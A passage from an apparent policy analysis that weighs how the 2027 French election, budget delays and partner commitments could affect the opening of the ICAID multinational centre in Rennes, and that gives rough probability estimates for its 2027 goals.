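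The election result could affect more than the timetable. The National Rally led most first-round polls in 2025, and its 2022 candidate, Marine Le Pen, proposed taking France out of NATO's integrated command. A president from that party might be suspicious of sharing French technology with Germany and of an eventual application to NATO, but might like a French-led centre outside the alliance. Although leaving NATO's scheme made the project harder to explain in Poland, it may have made it slightly safer in French politics.

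A new government is more likely to neglect ICAID than to cancel it. The centre is cheap, its staff would mostly be officers the state pays anyway, and closing it would annoy four allies while saving almost nothing. But if the texts are not ready for signature before the election, officials may have to wait until autumn for a minister to have time to review them. The partners may also hesitate to sign with a government that has only weeks left in office.

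Italy and Poland are also due to hold parliamentary elections by the end of 2027. These are a smaller risk, since a new defence minister rarely has strong views on a matter as small as four posts in Rennes.

#### Money in France

Budget cuts are unlikely to threaten a centre that costs a few million euros a year. France's public finances are weak, with a deficit above 5% of GDP in 2025, but defence is one of the few areas where governments have wanted to spend more. In July 2025 Macron set a target of €64 billion for the 2027 defence budget.

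A late budget is a more realistic problem. France began both 2025 and 2026 without one, because the National Assembly had no majority, and passed each budget only in February. Until then, a special law let the state collect taxes and keep existing services running, but ministries could start very little new work. If the same happened in early 2027, the ministry could still lend ICAID some offices and officers, but it would have trouble hiring civilians, fitting out secure rooms or promising the partners a French contribution at the March meeting.

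#### How likely the 2027 goals are

ICAID has perhaps a four in five chance of opening in some form by the end of 2027, most likely with a French director, a largely French staff and a few foreign officers. Helsinki shows that a small group can start within months of signing, and France has too much prestige at stake to let 2027 pass without opening the centre. At least three of the four partners will probably sign, since they would commit little by joining and would gain a say over rules that could affect their companies.

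The chance that all 34 posts are filled and the whole programme is running by then is much lower, perhaps one in ten. No comparable centre has managed this so quickly. The ministry may still announce full operational capability in December 2027, because outside NATO's scheme no independent team would check the claim. The number of foreign staff working in Rennes would be a better measure of progress than that announcement.

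If the partners sign a memorandum at the March meeting that sets a number of posts for each country, a summer opening is very likely. If they issue another joint statement of support and leave the costs and posts undecided, the centre's real start will probably slip into 2028.
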